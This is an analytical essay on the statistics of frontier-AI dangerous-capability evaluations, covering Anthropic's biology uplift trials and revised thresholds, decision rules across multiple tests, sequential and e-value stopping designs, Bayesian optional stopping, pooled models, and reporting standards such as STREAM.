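To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% ± 13%, people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%.

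For later models, Anthropic relied on a different task, in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for a challenging virus. The grading scheme has 18 points where a single error, called a critical failure, would ruin the procedure.

| Model | People with the model, and without | Result | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | 8–10 in each group | 2.53 times the control score | At most 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | Could not rule out ASL-3 |
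| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 and 11 | 1.97 times the control score, 5.8 critical failures | Over 2 times, or under 4.5 failures | Below ASL-4 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 and 6 | 6.6 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures | Below ASL-4 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 and 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures | CB-1 safeguards, below CB-2 |

The Mythos Preview trial had 28 participants. Anthropic lists six people with only the internet, ten with Opus 4.6 and 12 with Mythos Preview, as well as five runs in which the model worked without a person. The trial is sometimes described as having 33 participants, who scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the groups add up to 33 only if those five runs are counted. Only 18 people were in the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet.

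The two scores appear only in a chart, not in the card's text. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the control score as 0.27. The chart also includes the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, so 0.37 and 0.27 may be scores for different control groups. The difference matters because the original threshold for this task was a doubling, and 0.64 is 1.7 times 0.37 but 2.4 times 0.27.

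Comparisons between models are also unreliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model at the time. The Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task instead of four, and with ten people in each group, chance could also explain much of the gap. Anthropic first reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures for the Opus 4.5 group, then changed these to 0.61 and 5.6 in a later card without explaining why.

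For Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic ran the exercises described earlier and judged both models to be below CB-2.

### Results just below the threshold

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic did rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70.

A formal test supports both conclusions. The card doesn't define its ± figures, but if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the uplift is about 3.4 for Opus 4 and 2.3 for Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4's limit is below 2.8. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the upper limits are about 4.0 and 2.8, so Sonnet 4 is borderline.

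No model could have reached the higher threshold, an uplift of five times, because the control score was 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that. Anthropic offered "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the highest possible value was 0.75.

Opus 4.5 came even closer to its threshold. Its score of 0.668 and uplift of 1.97 imply a control score of about 0.339. If the 11 people in the control group had averaged half a percentage point less, the uplift would have reached 2. A trial this small cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. If this trial was about as precise as the Opus 4 trial (taking the ± figures as standard deviations), only a measured uplift below about 1.5 would have ruled out a doubling.

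Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the rule-out threshold. It had some reason to be less strict than with Opus 4, because it regarded the new limits as highly conservative and other tests also suggested that the model fell short of ASL-4. But comparing an average with a limit does not control the chance of missing a capability. If a model's true uplift were exactly at the limit, about half of all such trials would produce an average below it.

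### A threshold that moved

Anthropic preregistered the two thresholds for the Opus 4.5 trial but said it might update them. Three months later, it lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, "after further analysis and consultation with experts", and no longer mentioned the doubling of scores. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures were above both the old and new thresholds. But it mattered for Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.3 failures and would have crossed the original threshold.

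Other details in the card show how clearly it would have done so. The best protocol had two critical failures, and at most two of the 12 had fewer than four. This limits how much the results could have varied, so the 95% interval around 4.3 extends at least 0.5 and at most about 1.6 failures on either side. The interval therefore includes the old limit of 4.5 but not the new limit of 1.8, which means chance could explain why Mythos Preview fell below the old limit but not why it stayed above the new one.

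There is a good argument for changing the limit. Suppose a protocol has the same independent chance of failure at each of the 18 points. At an average of 4.5 failures, only about one protocol in 180 would have no failures. A group could therefore cross the old threshold while almost every protocol was still useless. At an average of 1.8, about 15% would have none.

But the same calculation suggests that the new limit may be too lenient. If ten people each wrote a protocol at that level, there would be an 80% chance that at least one protocol had no critical failure, compared with about 5% at the old limit. Carrying out the protocol would still be difficult, as Anthropic emphasizes, but a warning threshold should be crossed before anyone is likely to write one without a critical failure.

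A developer that revises a limit whenever a model approaches it will never find that a model has crossed it, however accurate the tests are. The problem remains even when each revision has good reasons, because a developer looks harder for flaws in a limit that is about to constrain it. Anthropic could have reduced the doubt by announcing the new limit before the next trial began and reporting later results against both the old limit and the new one.

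### What "cannot rule out" commits the company to

When Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, it applied ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that the model had the capability. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". The ASL-3 rules required Anthropic to meet seven criteria, make its protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and strengthen its security against theft of the model.

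Anthropic stopped using ASLs as thresholds in 2026, but it handles the CB-1 threshold in much the same way. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, so it used automated filters to block dangerous requests and restricted who could get exemptions.

There is no such commitment when a single test can't rule out a capability. Under the rules for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, crossing a rule-out threshold meant only that the test could no longer help rule out the capability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made a decision based on "the totality of the evidence".

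In Anthropic's tests of automated AI research, for example, a score below 0.6 on one set of tasks was supposed to rule out a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so Anthropic turned to other evidence, including surveys of its staff. None of the 18 employees surveyed about Opus 4.5 thought it could replace such a researcher. Of the 16 surveyed about Opus 4.6, five thought it already could or probably could within three months.

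Anthropic contacted those five people and found that each had either had a different threshold in mind or was more pessimistic on reflection. Checking surprising answers is sensible, but the company describes no similar check on the 11 who had said no. If an evaluator questions only the answers that suggest danger, the count of such answers can fall but not rise. Anthropic also set no rule-out threshold for this survey, although it had set one for the previous survey.

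### Three ways to combine 20 tests

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm for a harmless model. If one alarm is enough to trigger safeguards, a harmless model will trigger them with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The same rule gives good protection against missed capabilities. If any alarm triggers safeguards, the developer clears a model only when every test rules out the capability it measures. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a capability that is present. If a model has one dangerous capability, the developer can wrongly clear it only if the test for that capability misses it. Requiring the model to pass 19 other tests can't make a wrong clearance more likely, so the chance stays at or below 5% without any correction. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle.

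The principle fails if a developer clears a model when any one test rules out the capability. If the tests cover 20 prerequisites, a model that has them all would appear to lack at least one 64% of the time. The rule can seem reasonable for such tests because a person who can't do an essential step can't do the whole task.

| Decision rule | Error | Chance with 20 independent tests |
|---|---|---|
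| Any alarm triggers safeguards | Safeguards for a harmless model | 64% |
| Clear the model only if every test rules out its capability | Clearing a dangerous model | At most 5% |
| Clear the model if any test rules out the capability | Clearing a dangerous model | Up to 64% |

Anthropic's practice has been between the last two rules. It found that its automated ASL-4 tests could no longer rule much out for Opus 4.6, so it relied on uplift trials and expert opinion. It has also dropped saturated tests, on which models already score near the top, from later cards. Removing an uninformative test is reasonable, but the 5% guarantee requires a model to pass every test on the original list. If a developer keeps dropping the tests a model fails, it will eventually clear the model on the few that remain.

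Related tests give fewer false alarms, because a harmless model that gets lucky on one tends to get lucky on others. If the 20 scores follow a bell curve and any two of them have the same correlation, the chance of at least one false alarm falls as follows:

| Correlation between tests | Chance that a harmless model triggers safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 | 5% |

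Correlation between the tests does not change the 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model, but it does affect how far below 5% the actual rate is. A model with all 20 capabilities would almost never pass 20 independent tests, but if the tests were perfectly correlated, it would pass them all up to 5% of the time.

The developer does need a correction if it makes a separate claim about each capability, as in the earlier example with ten capabilities. A claim such as "the model can't do this task" may lead to looser safeguards for that task alone, even when the model fails other tests.

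These guarantees all depend on each test having a known error rate, and most of the tests in Anthropic's cards don't have one. The rule for its expert panel is an exception, because it is specific enough to check. Anthropic said it would see a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top rating for uplift. More than a dozen biology experts took part for Mythos Preview, and none gave the top rating. With 13 experts, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would give that rating is 21%, which is below a third, if the panel was typical. But only two experts tested the model on chemical weapons, so they could not have reached the minimum of three by themselves.

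In the scenario trial, ten people used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have counted even one plan as notable if it was credible, the model had substantially improved it, and the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

Comparing new models with earlier ones is another way to miss a capability. If each new model raised scores by half a standard deviation, a comparison of two groups of ten would find a significant difference only about one time in five, though four such steps would add up to a very large gain. In its Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in another biology test.

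### Repeated tests of checkpoints and models

Anthropic runs its automated biology tests on several snapshots of a model from different points in training and reports the highest score on each test. Repeated testing can bias the conclusion in either direction, depending on how the developer uses the results.

Suppose a developer tests five snapshots that all have a dangerous capability, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the developer acts on the highest score, it will miss the capability only if all five tests do, which happens about once in 3,000 times. If it instead releases the first snapshot whose test misses the capability, it has a 67% chance of releasing a dangerous model. Acting on the highest score also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five harmless snapshots has an independent 5% chance of causing one, there is a 23% chance of at least one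 false alarm.

The uplift trials don't have this protection. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the trials for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on a single earlier snapshot of each model, and relied on the automated tests to show that it was as capable as the released model. But two snapshots can have similar scores on a saturated test even if one is much more capable than the other. Anthropic acknowledged that the Sonnet 4 snapshot in the Opus 4 trial was probably less capable than the final model, but didn't expect this to change its decision.

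Errors also accumulate across models. Even if each release decision about a dangerous model had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, ten such decisions would include at least one error 40% of the time. Anthropic now releases models often enough that a low chance of error on each card doesn't ensure a low chance of error over a year.

### Judgement or fixed rules

The best argument for using judgement instead of a fixed rule is that many of the tests are poor. Anthropic found that models could do well on some computational biology tasks by looking up the answers, and that human grading made one set of weapons questions unreliable. Under a fixed rule, errors like these could lead Anthropic to impose or remove safeguards. Judgement also made the Opus 4 decision more cautious, since the model's uplift would have been acceptable under a literal reading of the threshold.

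The main argument against relying on judgement is that nobody can calculate how often it goes wrong, and the people exercising it work for a company that wants to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. It objects that the decision depended too much on the subjective views of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also argues that Anthropic may have given the model too little compute on one automated test, and that outside experts should have checked the company's claims about chemical and biological risk.

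Anthropic has conceded part of this criticism. In the Mythos Preview card, it wrote that its conclusions "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It said the model had saturated many of its most objective tests, and the remaining evidence, such as trends and staff reports, was noisier or less reliable. This explains the use of judgement but doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic is judging its own product.

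As a compromise, staff could add safeguards that no test had triggered, but could waive triggered safeguards only if new data justified it. This rule would have allowed the Opus 4 decision. Opus 4.5's score of 0.604 on the research tasks would have required safeguards until Anthropic ran a better test, even though the score was only 0.004 above the limit.

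## Sequential tests and pooled models: designs that permit early stopping and small samples

A developer that commits to fixed rules for its safeguards can still choose when to stop testing, and that choice can change the result. Psychologists found that checking data repeatedly as they accumulate produces false positives, but evaluators have good reasons to stop early, such as the cost of long agent tasks. Statisticians have developed tests that allow early stopping, as well as pooled models for evaluations with only a few trials on each task.

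### How results can decide when testing ends

Stopping at a model's first success tends to overstate its success rate, and extending only the promising runs overstates the average progress. Both practices make a false alarm more likely.

Ending elicitation once a score looks safe biases the result in the other direction, toward low scores. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the limit, so a single test gives a score below it about half the time. A developer who accepts a low score, but improves the setup and tests again after a high one, has two chances to get a low score. If the changes make no difference, the final score will be below the limit about 75% of the time.

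The same thing can happen in the test for absence. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 attempts with no successes allowed. If the model doesn't qualify, the evaluator extends the test to 93 attempts with one success allowed, and if it still doesn't qualify, to 124 with two. This procedure will wrongly clear a model whose true success rate is exactly at the 5% limit about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

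There is little public evidence of how often any of this happens. AISI extended only some runs in its April 2026 chart and did not explain how it chose them, so it may have selected them by their results, but this isn't documented. Similarly, Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers in a staff survey. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers elicit too little and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. That criticism is about weak elicitation and doesn't show that anyone stopped testing because a score looked safe.

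Some early stopping is harmless because it doesn't depend on the scores. METR's ten-day limits on access are one example, and the benchmark cut short in the computer-based novice study is another.

### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and an evaluator stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. A success on the fourth attempt becomes a reported rate of 25%. The average reported rate is

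−p ln(p)/(1 − p)

which is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9, or about 26%, for p = 0.1. The average is so high because one evaluation in ten succeeds immediately and reports 100%. About 41% of evaluations report at least 20%, double the true rate.

No sensible correction exists for a single success. The only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, which averages 10% but is useless in any one evaluation. If the evaluator instead plans to stop at the r-th success, where r is at least two, the unbiased estimate after n attempts is

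(r − 1)/(n − 1)

With r = 2 and p = 0.1, this estimate averages 10%, while the raw rate of 2/n averages about 17%. The bias in the raw rate shrinks as r grows. In a 1959 debate, republished online as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021), the statistician Maurice Bartlett gave the example of six successes in 100 attempts. The unbiased estimate is 6/100 if the researcher fixed the number of attempts, and 5/99 if the researcher stopped at the sixth success.

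Bartlett also thought that unbiased estimates were unimportant, and noted that the number of attempts per success is already unbiased under this stopping rule. If the first success comes on the fourth attempt, an evaluator could therefore report that it took four attempts, and add an interval. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.6% to 71%, which shows how imprecise the 25% estimate is.

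### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets an evaluator check the results after every attempt. The evaluator must first choose two success rates to compare, such as 5% for a dangerous model and 1% for an acceptable one. The evaluator might then accept a 5% chance of clearing the dangerous model and a 5% chance of failing to clear the acceptable one.

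The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far at the acceptable rate divided by their probability at the dangerous rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. After 30 failures the ratio is 3.4, and a success on the next attempt would cut it to 0.7.

The evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model and β the chance of failing to clear an acceptable one. Here that is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), or 1/19, the evaluator stops and treats the model as dangerous. Between the two boundaries, testing continues. These rules can be turned into a table before the first attempt:

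| Successes so far | Clear the model at attempt | Treat it as dangerous if the latest success came by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

Each success adds about 40 to the number of attempts needed to clear the model. By exact calculation, the test has a 5.0% chance of clearing a dangerous model with a 5% success rate and a 97% chance of clearing an acceptable one with a 1% rate. It takes about 112 attempts on average for the acceptable model and 79 for the dangerous one. A fixed test with similar error rates needs 181 attempts, so the sequential test needs 38% fewer for the acceptable model. This fits the result of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose sequential test for absence needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

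Among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest attempts on average when the true rate equals either of the two chosen rates. It can take longer when the true rate falls between them. Testing a model with a true rate of 2.5% would take about 160 attempts on average, and some tests would run well past 200. The evaluator would clear such a model slightly more than half the time, so the two rates need to be chosen as carefully as the error rates.

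Savings from early stopping are easy to overstate. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether an AI agent has become less reliable, compares a fixed test of 109 trials with a sequential test that distinguishes a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. It reports that the sequential test takes an average of 52 trials if the agent has not regressed and 34 if it has. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the saving for a regressed agent is closer to half than to the 69% in the paper.

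Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average number of attempts a test needs when the model never succeeds. The bound applies to any valid evaluator, however it adapts. For a single task and a 5% limit, it is ln 20/−ln 0.95, or 58.4 failures. A fixed test that allows no successes needs 59. Wald's test needs 72 in this example because it allows the evaluator to continue after a success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who chooses the acceptance rule after seeing the responses has to recalculate the error rate for the whole procedure.

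### Planned looks and always-valid tests

Checking after every attempt is impractical for a laboratory trial, and sometimes for agents that run in parallel. A group-sequential design uses a few planned looks, each with a stricter standard than a single test would need, to keep the total error within its limit. In the same example, the evaluator could look after 72, 112, 152 and 192 attempts and clear the model if it has at most zero, one, two or three successes respectively. The chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true success rate is at the 5% limit is 4.7%.

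Allowing early stopping usually means planning for a larger maximum sample in uplift trials whose scores are normally distributed. With five equally spaced looks at the data and 80% power, the Pocock design, which uses the same significance level at every look, has a maximum sample about 23% larger than that of a fixed trial. The O'Brien–Fleming design adds only about 3%, but its early thresholds are so strict that a trial rarely stops early unless the effect is large.

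Always-valid tests let the evaluator stop at any moment, for any reason. Many use e-values, which Patra and Jha describe as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In a rule-out test, the hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at least 5%. If it is, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator who clears the model only when the bettor reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general form of this limit, known as Ville's inequality.

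The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is one such bet. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that an e-value test of this kind is Wald's test without the lower boundary. It also describes the main trade-off, which is that conventional adaptive designs are meant to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-value tests leave some of it unused in exchange for flexibility. This flexibility lets the evaluator stop when the budget runs out and report the result as unresolved, or raise more money and continue.

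| Design | Average attempts if the true rate is 1% | Maximum attempts | Chance of clearing that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, up to 3 successes | 153 | 153 | 93% |
| Fixed, up to 4 successes | 181 | 181 | 96% |
| Four planned looks | 110 | 192 | 91% |
| Wald's test | 112 | No limit | 97% |
| E-value threshold of 20 | 122 | No limit | 100% eventually |

All five designs keep the chance of clearing a model with a 5% rate at or below 5%.

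The test's power depends heavily on the choice of bet. If the bettor stakes everything on the model never succeeding, the winnings reach $20 after 59 failures, the same number the fixed test requires. But a single success bankrupts the bettor for good, and a model with a 1% success rate has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* warns that a badly designed sequential test can be valid and still have no power.

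The number of trials required also grows as the two rates get closer. In Kaur's comparison of a 1% harm rate with half that rate, 458 trials with no harm lower the odds of danger tenfold. Lowering them 20-fold, as an e-value threshold of 20 requires, takes 595 such trials, about twice the 299 needed to conclude with a fixed test that the rate is below 1%.

The corresponding tool for estimation is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance, but the intervals in a confidence sequence are wider. One simple confidence sequence gives equal weight to all success rates. After 100 failures in a row, its upper limit is 7.3%, compared with 3.0% for the fixed test, and it needs 158 failures to get below 5%. In return, the evaluator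 doesn't have to fix either the stopping point or the limit in advance.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to narrow these intervals faster by using earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. The intervals remain valid even if the predictions based on those results are wrong, but they narrow more slowly when the predictions are poor or the evaluator concentrates on too few questions. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than the adaptive methods.

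### Does the stopping rule matter?

Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in 1963 that the stopping rule does not affect how data should be interpreted, contrary to the assumption behind all these designs. On their Bayesian view, a researcher may collect data until the point is clear or the money runs out, without adjusting the conclusion.

The argument rests on the likelihood ratio. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, the probability of that exact sequence is p(1 − p)¹⁹, whether the evaluator planned 20 attempts or planned to stop at the first success. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains that a stopping rule can make some results more common, but it does so equally under both hypotheses and so cancels out of the ratio. The paper also says that researchers who report conventional error rates must account for the stopping rule, and that ignoring it "is really no better than making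 up data".

At the 1959 debate, Peter Armitage said that if a researcher deliberately continues until the data depart far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Leonard Savage replied with an example of two urns, one holding three red balls and one black, the other three black and one red. Suppose someone draws from the mostly black urn, replacing each ball, until the evidence favors the mostly red urn by more than ten to one. That requires three more red draws than black, and the chance of this ever happening is one in 27, even with unlimited draws. In general, the chance of reaching misleading odds of ten to one is at most one in ten.

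The same arithmetic keeps e-value tests valid under optional stopping, so Bayesians and frequentists agree about likelihood ratios between two exact hypotheses. They disagree when a hypothesis covers many possible values, such as "the success rate is above 5%", because a Bayesian then needs a prior over those values.

Jeffrey Rouder defended the Bayesian position in 2014 with simulations. He generated data from two hypotheses and kept sampling until the odds reached ten to one or the sample reached 25. He found that the reported odds were correct on average. When the odds were 3.5 to one, for example, the favored hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other.

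de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, repeated this test and agreed with the result, but argued that it depends on drawing the true effects from the same prior that the analyst uses. Most researchers use default priors, which they choose for convenience and would not bet on. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations, the reported odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample and much too high with optional stopping.

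Some default priors also depend on the design. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for success rates, changes with the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses it can't claim that the rule is irrelevant. When a model's only success comes on attempt 20, the posterior mean success rate is 7.1% if the evaluator planned 20 attempts and 4.9% if the evaluator planned to stop at the first success.

The conventional guarantee has an advantage for release decisions because it bounds the error rate for every model at or above the limit, while the Bayesian guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior. A regulator who suspects that a developer chose when to stop would want the conventional guarantee. But a Bayesian analysis would also be hard to manipulate by stopping early if both sides accepted the prior in advance, as Savage's urns show.

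### A Bayesian stopping method for model evaluations

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a method of this kind for evaluating language models, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). A program called optstop keeps testing until the credible interval for the success rate (97% by default) is narrow enough. A target width of 0.05 means a precision of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The program can stop testing a single question or a whole group of questions, and it also stops if the interval is barely narrowing any more.

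Stopping when an estimate is precise is less risky than stopping when it is favorable, because the rule isn't designed to reach a particular conclusion. It can still give a misleading estimate when success is rare, because a run of failures can quickly narrow the interval before any success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target width.

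Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, with three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned trials, usually ten attempts at each of 200 questions. The program ran every trial but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early estimate with the full result. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The early estimates differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

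These savings came from large evaluations. For pass-or-fail scores, the program would still have used 318 trials in the weakest setting and 815 in the middle one, far more than most dangerous capability evaluations have in total.

None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard for rare successes, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it the program continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, probably because the prior favors moderate success rates, so stopping early in this case would have made a false alarm more likely.

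However, that simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. If the program compares its threshold with the same estimate of 2.7%, the default safeguard would not have been active at trial 120. Evaluators looking for rare capabilities should set the threshold higher than the default.

The intervals also contain the true rate less often than they should. In further simulations of the pass-or-fail model, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. When the true rate was exactly zero, they never contained it, partly because the model doesn't allow rates below 0.25%. Pilditch says that the program guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it is right. An evaluator making a rule-out claim needs a guarantee of how often the interval is right, so optstop is better suited to measuring performance than to showing that a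 capability is absent.

### Error bars for small benchmarks

Sequential designs save trials but don't fix a poor interval. The table shows how badly the usual error bars, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against below a few hundred datapoints, perform for a model with a true success rate of 5%:

| Attempts | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 88% |
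| 300 | 93% |

With 20 attempts, the usual interval excludes the true success rate almost only when the model never succeeds, because the interval then has zero width. These errors therefore mainly lead evaluators to miss capabilities. Exact intervals and simple Bayesian ones avoid this failure and are no harder to calculate.

An evaluator also has to decide which quantity the interval should estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, with 100 attempts at each. Its benchmark accuracy is almost exactly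 50%. But if the ten tasks are a random sample of a larger set, the model might solve anywhere from 19% to 81% of that set.

Threat assessments usually concern generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't use the benchmark's tasks. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### What pooling adds when each task has few trials

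Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. They tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages and had narrower intervals, but it needs more assumptions about how questions vary.

Evaluators can also use such models to see where more data would help. In an example from NIST, several language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. Results varied more between questions in the set about tables of penguins, while the language models were less consistent on the same question in the set about logical fallacies. An evaluator could therefore learn more by adding new questions to the penguin set and by repeating the existing questions in the logical fallacy set.

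UK AISI's *HiBayES* uses Bayesian versions of similar statistical models, grouping repeated attempts within questions and questions within subjects. The institute tried it on one language model across several benchmarks, on a comparison of two language models, and on GAIA, a set of agent tasks that language models tended to solve either always or never. Conventional tests handled the uneven benchmarks poorly, but their estimates of the difference between the two language models were similar to those from HiBayES. The institute says the method can compare many language models without further statistical adjustments. Pooling replaces a correction for multiple comparisons, as in the models that Greenland and Hofman prefer, but only if the statistical model describes the tasks well.

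The benefit comes from partial pooling, the same shrinkage towards the average as in the laboratory trial's Bayesian analysis. The fewer trials a task has, the further its estimate moves. Suppose the tasks in a set have an average success rate of 5%, and their true rates vary by about five percentage points (a standard deviation). One standard model treats this knowledge as equivalent to 20 earlier attempts at each task with one success. The pooled estimate after s successes in n new attempts is then

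(1 + s)/(20 + n)

With ten attempts per task, the typical error of a raw success rate is 6.7 percentage points. Pooling reduces this to 3.9 points, which would otherwise take 30 attempts per task. When all ten attempts at a task fail, pooling also gives a more sensible estimate, 3.3% instead of 0%.

### How pooling can hide a dangerous result

Now suppose that one task differs from the rest of the set, and the model's true success rate on it is 60%. After six successes in ten attempts, the pooled estimate is 7/30, or 23%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 40%, which excludes the true rate. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any task above 25%, the raw result would trigger them but the pooled estimate would not. If the model kept succeeding in six of every ten attempts, the pooled estimate would reach 50% only after 90 attempts in total.

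| Successes in ten attempts | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% |
| 6 | 60% | 23% |

Pooling reduces the average error and causes no problem for most of the tasks, but the average error is the wrong thing to minimize when one dangerous task matters more than many harmless ones. The pooled estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that the tasks are alike. Six successes in ten attempts would be extremely unlikely for a task with a true success rate near 5%, so that result is strong evidence that the task doesn't belong with the others.

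A full hierarchical model would partly correct for this, because an extreme result increases the estimated variation between tasks and so reduces the shrinkage. The correction is weak if the set has many harmless tasks. Evaluators can also use a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks an extreme task's estimate only slightly, or pool the most dangerous tasks separately. Separate pooling works only if they choose the groups before seeing the results.

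In Pilditch's own validation, three of the nine settings were individually too uncertain to show that early stopping made no practical difference, but all nine passed after pooling. Two of the three passed because pooling shrank their estimates towards those of the other settings, which is reasonable if early stopping works similarly in all of them. The third passed partly because the pooled analysis allowed a difference of 0.2 points on the original ten-point scale (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), twice the limit in the individual test.

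For a rule-in claim, the raw count on a single task should take priority over the pooled estimate, because pooling doesn't invalidate six verified successes. Pooled estimates are more useful for predicting performance on similar tasks. If the two differ, a developer can fix a new sample size in advance, run that many more attempts at the unusual task, and analyze them separately.

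## Reporting standards and what published reports disclose

A sequential test has its stated error rate only if the evaluator follows the stopping rule, and readers can't check this unless they know the rule. They also need to know how many attempts the evaluator made, which setups it tried and which analysis it planned. Several groups have written disclosure standards for evaluators. Some of these would reveal repeated attempts, but few would reveal that an evaluator had stopped early.

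### STREAM's criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford, the policy institute GovAI, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

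STREAM has 28 criteria, each worth half a point for the minimum information and a full point for all or most of the rest. They cover sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts by itself. For uplift studies, there is only preliminary guidance. The score measures how well a developer reports a test and not how good the test is, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. These are the criteria most relevant to sampling error and selective reporting:

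| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions or tasks attempted | If these were a subset, the size of the full test and how the evaluator chose them |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs behind it |
| Elicitation | The methods used, including prompts, tools and any best-of-n sampling | Details such as token limits, time limits and sampling settings |
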